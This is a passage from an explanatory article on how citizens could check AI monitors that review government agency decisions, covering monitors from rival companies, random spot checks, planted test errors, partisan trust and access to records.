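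One proposal is for an audit office, a newspaper and a legal aid group to each run a monitor from a different company. When the monitors disagreed about a decision, people would know to examine it, even if they understood none of the software. This protection is limited because only a few companies make the most capable models, so monitors from different companies may run on the same model and share its mistakes.

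Spot checks are a stronger reply, because they don't require anyone to understand the monitor. An alarm is fairly easy to check if it points to a particular payslip or a missing document, but a decision that the monitor passed is harder to judge. An auditor could draw 300 of these passed decisions at random and have people review them. If 1% of all passed decisions were wrong, the auditor would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The review would take about 150 hours, or eight hours each for a grand jury of 19.

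Such a sample would expose a badly broken monitor but would rarely catch a good one's mistakes. In the example with 200 errors, the single monitor missed only 20 among the nearly 99,000 decisions it passed. A sample of 300 would have about a 6% chance of including one. Auditors could learn more by planting errors, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans to test the staff. If the monitor missed 60 of 100 planted errors, people could see that it was unreliable without knowing how it worked.

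Citizens would still have to trust whoever ran these tests, but they already have to trust auditors whose work they can't check. The tests would need the attention of perhaps a few dozen people, not millions. Caputo adds that the alternative is often no review at all, since agencies make millions of decisions that no one outside them will ever see. He says his plan would fail if the cost of auditing AI systems rose as fast as their complexity.

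Party loyalty is another difficulty. Americans tend to trust federal information more when their own party holds the presidency, and they might judge a monitor by who paid for it. Opposing groups could respond by running their own monitors on the same records. If monitors funded by the president's supporters and opponents found the same wrongful refusals, the finding would be hard to dismiss as partisan.

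That requires open records, which are easier to provide on some subjects than others. Brazil could publish its deputies' restaurant bills because the deputies were spending public money. A benefits office can't publish its claimants' medical histories, but it could let several independent auditors see the files in confidence, and a judge could do the same for the experts on both sides of a lawsuit. Caputo suggests a similar arrangement for software companies that claim their models are trade secrets. None of this helps if an agency deletes its records, as the US Transportation Department does with most prompts after seven days.
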